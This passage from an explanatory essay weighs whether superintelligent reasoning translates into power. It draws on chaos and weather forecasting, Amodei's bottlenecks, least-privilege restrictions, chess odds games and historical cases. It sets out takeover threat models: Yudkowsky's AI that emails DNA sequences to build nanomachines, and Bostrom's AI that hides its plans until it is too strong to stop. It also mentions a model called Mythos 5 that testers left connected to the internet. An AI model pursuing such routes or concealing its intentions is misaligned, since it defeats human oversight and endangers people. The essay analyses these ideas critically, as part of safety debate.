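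Whether or not Deutsch is right, a difference in speed can decide a contest. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponents can do in one day what would take them nearly three years. If both sides are looking for the same flaw in a computer system, the slower side may be able to find it but do so too late. A difference in memory can have the same effect, because someone who cannot keep a whole plan in mind may miss a conflict between two parts of it.

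People can use fast computers too, as the fifth step suggests, but they still have to absorb what the computers produce. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill about 60,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages a day would finish it in 16 years, unless a person or an AI found a shorter explanation first.

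## How far better reasoning turns into power over the world

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to measure the world before predicting what happens in it. Measurements are never exact, and in some systems a tiny measurement error soon leads to a large error in the prediction. To get its way, an agent needs not only good predictions but also things like money, equipment, time and people who will do what it asks.

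### Errors that double

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew where everything in the universe was and every force acting on it. He thought it would know the future as well as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a mind with unlimited intelligence could not predict everything, because many systems are chaotic, which means that uncertainty about them grows exponentially with time.

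A very simple rule can behave this way. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Here are two runs that start a thousandth apart:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

The rule involves no chance at all. But the gap between the runs doubles at every step, so someone who measured the starting number as 0.300 when it was really 0.301 would be badly wrong by the eighth step. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a quarter of the range, an initial error of $e$ allows about this many steps:

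$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{0.25}{e}\right)$$

An error of 0.001 allows 8 steps, and an error of 0.0005 allows 9. Each doubling of precision adds one step, so measuring a million times more precisely adds only 20.

Heninger (2023) works through the same problem for pinball, where the error in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error that began at the size of an atom is as large as the disks ($5^{12} \approx 244$ million). Quantum physics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position and speed exactly, so no amount of intelligence would predict its path much further.

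Good pinball players, though, wait for the ball to come near a flipper and hit it again, so they only have to predict a bounce or two ahead instead of 12. Chaos therefore limits a forecaster much more than an agent that can keep watching and correcting. An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the forecast, such as putting a roof on the stadium. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligent AI could do, but argues that it would not stop the AI from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

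Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for long. They admit that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. But manipulating someone doesn't always require precise prediction, since a fraudster can empty a victim's bank account without predicting every word the victim will say.

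### A better hurricane forecast

Weather is the classic chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Bauer et al. (2015) found that forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

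Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that improved on earlier ones by about a decade's worth of progress. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so DeepMind now runs 1,000 forecasts for each storm to estimate how likely each outcome is. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to early September, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

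The improvement surprised scientists because the model uses much coarser data than forecasters thought they needed to predict a storm's strength. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers AI weather models in general. Errors grow fastest in small, rapid movements of air and then spread to larger ones. Coarse training data leaves out the small movements, so a model learns their average effect on the large ones without their rapid error growth.

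Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Pangu-Weather, an AI model with separate versions that predict 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. But the team found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where they could control what the training data left out.

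Even the supposed two-week limit on forecasts may be too low. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the results matched the actual weather. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. However, they needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions. The same conditions reduced a different model's error by at most 21%, so some of the adjustments probably just cancelled out the first model's faults. The errors in the adjusted forecasts still doubled about every 5.8 days.

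Better reasoning has improved weather prediction, but it has not given anyone control of the weather. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The better forecast gave people longer to prepare but did not stop the storm. People also still make the decisions, as the title of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) indicates.

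### What intelligence needs to work with

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed what else limits a very intelligent AI in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots will not help. Amodei proposed asking in the same way how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what else the task needs:

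- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Time.** Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so an experiment on them takes as long as it takes.
- **Predictability.** Some systems are chaotic, so an AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Other people.** Laws require clinical trials, and people may refuse to change their habits.
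- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, of which two go on thinking and eight on waiting for experiments and trials. If a fraction $p$ of the work is thinking and an AI does that part $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $s = 1{,}000$, this is about 1.25. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would save just under two years. If it also halved the waiting, the drug would take four years.

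So a lot depends on whether an AI can reduce the waiting. Amodei thinks it increasingly could, for example by designing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would be extraordinarily fast, but the gain would be tenfold rather than thousandfold. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways around most of these bottlenecks.

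### Keeping capability and power apart

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the concept of "superintelligence" conflates capability with power. They think people became powerful mainly through their tools, since the human brain has changed little in tens of thousands of years while human power has grown enormously. People can use AI as a tool too, so they would not have to face a capable AI unaided.

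dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks that one diagram in the essay captures the heart of the dispute. People who worry about superintelligence expect greater capability to lead to greater power more or less automatically, and so concentrate on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful in the first place. They list ordinary engineering methods for this, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. An AI that books train tickets, for example, might get a payment card with a £200 limit and no access to the company's other accounts.

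These methods can work, since practical obstacles stopped Mythos 5 more often than anything else did in the simulated attacks. But in the real incident, the testers had left the model connected to the internet. Companies also have a commercial reason to give AI more access, because an agent that has to ask permission for everything saves less work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step in the argument, arguing that AI could be unlike any earlier technology even if it affects the world slowly at first. That is a fair point, but slow change still gives people more time to add restrictions.

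### Ways round the limits

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find routes to power that its designers never thought to block. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that has no body but can send email. It sends DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins when they arrive. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which the AI uses to build whatever it needs. He offers this as a minimum, since a smarter AI would presumably have a better plan.

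Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, relies less on any particular technology. He lists six kinds of task at which an AI might far outdo people: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Excelling at one could help it become good at the others. An AI that was good only at hacking, for instance, could steal computing power and use it to improve its other abilities. It could also hide its plans until it was too strong to stop.

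Yudkowsky's plan requires the AI to design working machines with almost no trial and error. Amodei's list gives a reason to doubt that this is possible, because nobody knows how much of biology one can work out without experiments. Bostrom's argument depends on the AI having enough access to use its first advantage.

The two sides disagree about things that people could measure:

- Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect a sufficiently advanced AI to be far better at both.
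- If Yudkowsky is right, the number of experiments needed for a new drug or material should fall steeply as models improve. If Amodei is right about the bottlenecks, it should fall more gradually.
- If restrictions can limit power separately from capability, a well-designed set should keep working as models get more capable. Yudkowsky would expect it to hold for a while and then fail in a way nobody had foreseen.

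The hurricane model is weak evidence on the first point. Forecasts had at least another day to gain, so experts were further from the limit of what anyone could predict than people sometimes assume. Elections may be different, because forecasters have far fewer past elections than past storms to learn from, and voters can react to the forecast.

### Giving up a rook

Chess lets researchers measure how far skill can make up for missing resources. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, specifically for odds games.

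The odds versions have done remarkably well against strong players. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives a month of results for the version that starts without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covers matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a slower event with prize money, along with results against top grandmasters. Players' ratings below are on the scale where an international master has about 2400 and the world's best have about 2800:

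| Missing piece | Opponents | Time per player | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Many players, average rating 2389 | Mostly a few minutes | 92% of the points |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | About 3 minutes | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 1900 to 2463, average 2166 | 90 minutes or more | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

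Without its queen, the chess program Leela Chess Zero still scores about half the points against players close to international master strength in games of a few minutes. In 2026 its developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over a series of games in which it gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at this speed, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

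*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that online results may overstate the program's strength. The Jerusalem event is better evidence, because its players had plenty of time and a reason to try hard. Even there, nobody beat the program at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores as high as 92%.

A perfect player with an extra rook would easily beat the chess program Leela, so Leela depends on its opponents' mistakes. According to *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, it chooses moves that would be bad against perfect play but are likely to confuse a person. It avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated until the person misses something. Skill makes up for having fewer resources only where opponents make mistakes that the stronger player can exploit. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses, because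 the child would make no mistakes to exploit.

Extra resources can also offset an opponent's advantage in skill. People played about 600 rating points better against the chess program that starts without a rook when they had 90 minutes rather than three minutes. Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that, with 90 minutes, an international master would score about half the points against it when it starts without a rook, and a strong grandmaster would do so when it starts without a knight.

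These results may not carry over to the world outside chess, for several reasons. The program knows the rules exactly and can see the whole board. It can lose a game and start again, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games, whereas an AI trying to seize power might get only one attempt. The human players could not ask a friend or another computer for help, add a piece halfway through, or switch the program off. An AI that can only answer questions might also be at a far greater disadvantage than a chess program missing a rook.

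Other differences would favour an AI. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves to watch for, but people defending a computer network or a country have to consider far more, including some that nobody has thought of. They might also not realise that an AI has started acting against them.

### Power that needs little reasoning

Some very powerful processes do not reason at all. Natural selection has no goals and cannot plan, but it produced eyes, wings and the human brain. It can also work quickly. In 2016, researchers at Harvard and the Technion in Israel filled a large tray with strips of jelly containing increasing doses of an antibiotic. There were so many bacteria that some had useful mutations by chance, and those bacteria spread into the next strip and multiplied. In about ten days, they could survive a dose 1,000 times higher than the one that had killed their ancestors.

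Epidemics gain their power in a similar way. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to over a million new cases in the twentieth round ($2^{20} \approx 1.05$ million). Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. It took people centuries to beat it through better reasoning, using vaccination and careful tracing of cases. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

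People who reason badly can also do enormous harm if they control enough resources. In 1958 the Chinese leader Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a plan to increase the country's production quickly. The government told people to kill sparrows because they ate grain, but sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. It had farmers plant seedlings much closer together, following a false theory that plants of the same kind do not compete. Local officials falsely reported record harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the plan in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. Mao remained chairman of the Communist Party until his death in 1976.

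This is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's claim that a system that ignores overwhelming evidence against its plans would never become powerful. Loosemore could reply that Mao had first reasoned well enough to win a civil war. But an agent can also be given power. An heir to a throne gets an army and a treasury however badly they reason, and a company can give an AI access to its bank accounts before finding out how good the AI's judgement is.

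If power means changing the world towards one's goals, bad reasoning limited Mao's power, because it led him to reduce the grain harvest he was trying to increase. But it did not limit the damage he did. An AI with poor judgement and control of an electricity grid could likewise fail at its goal and still leave millions of people without electricity.
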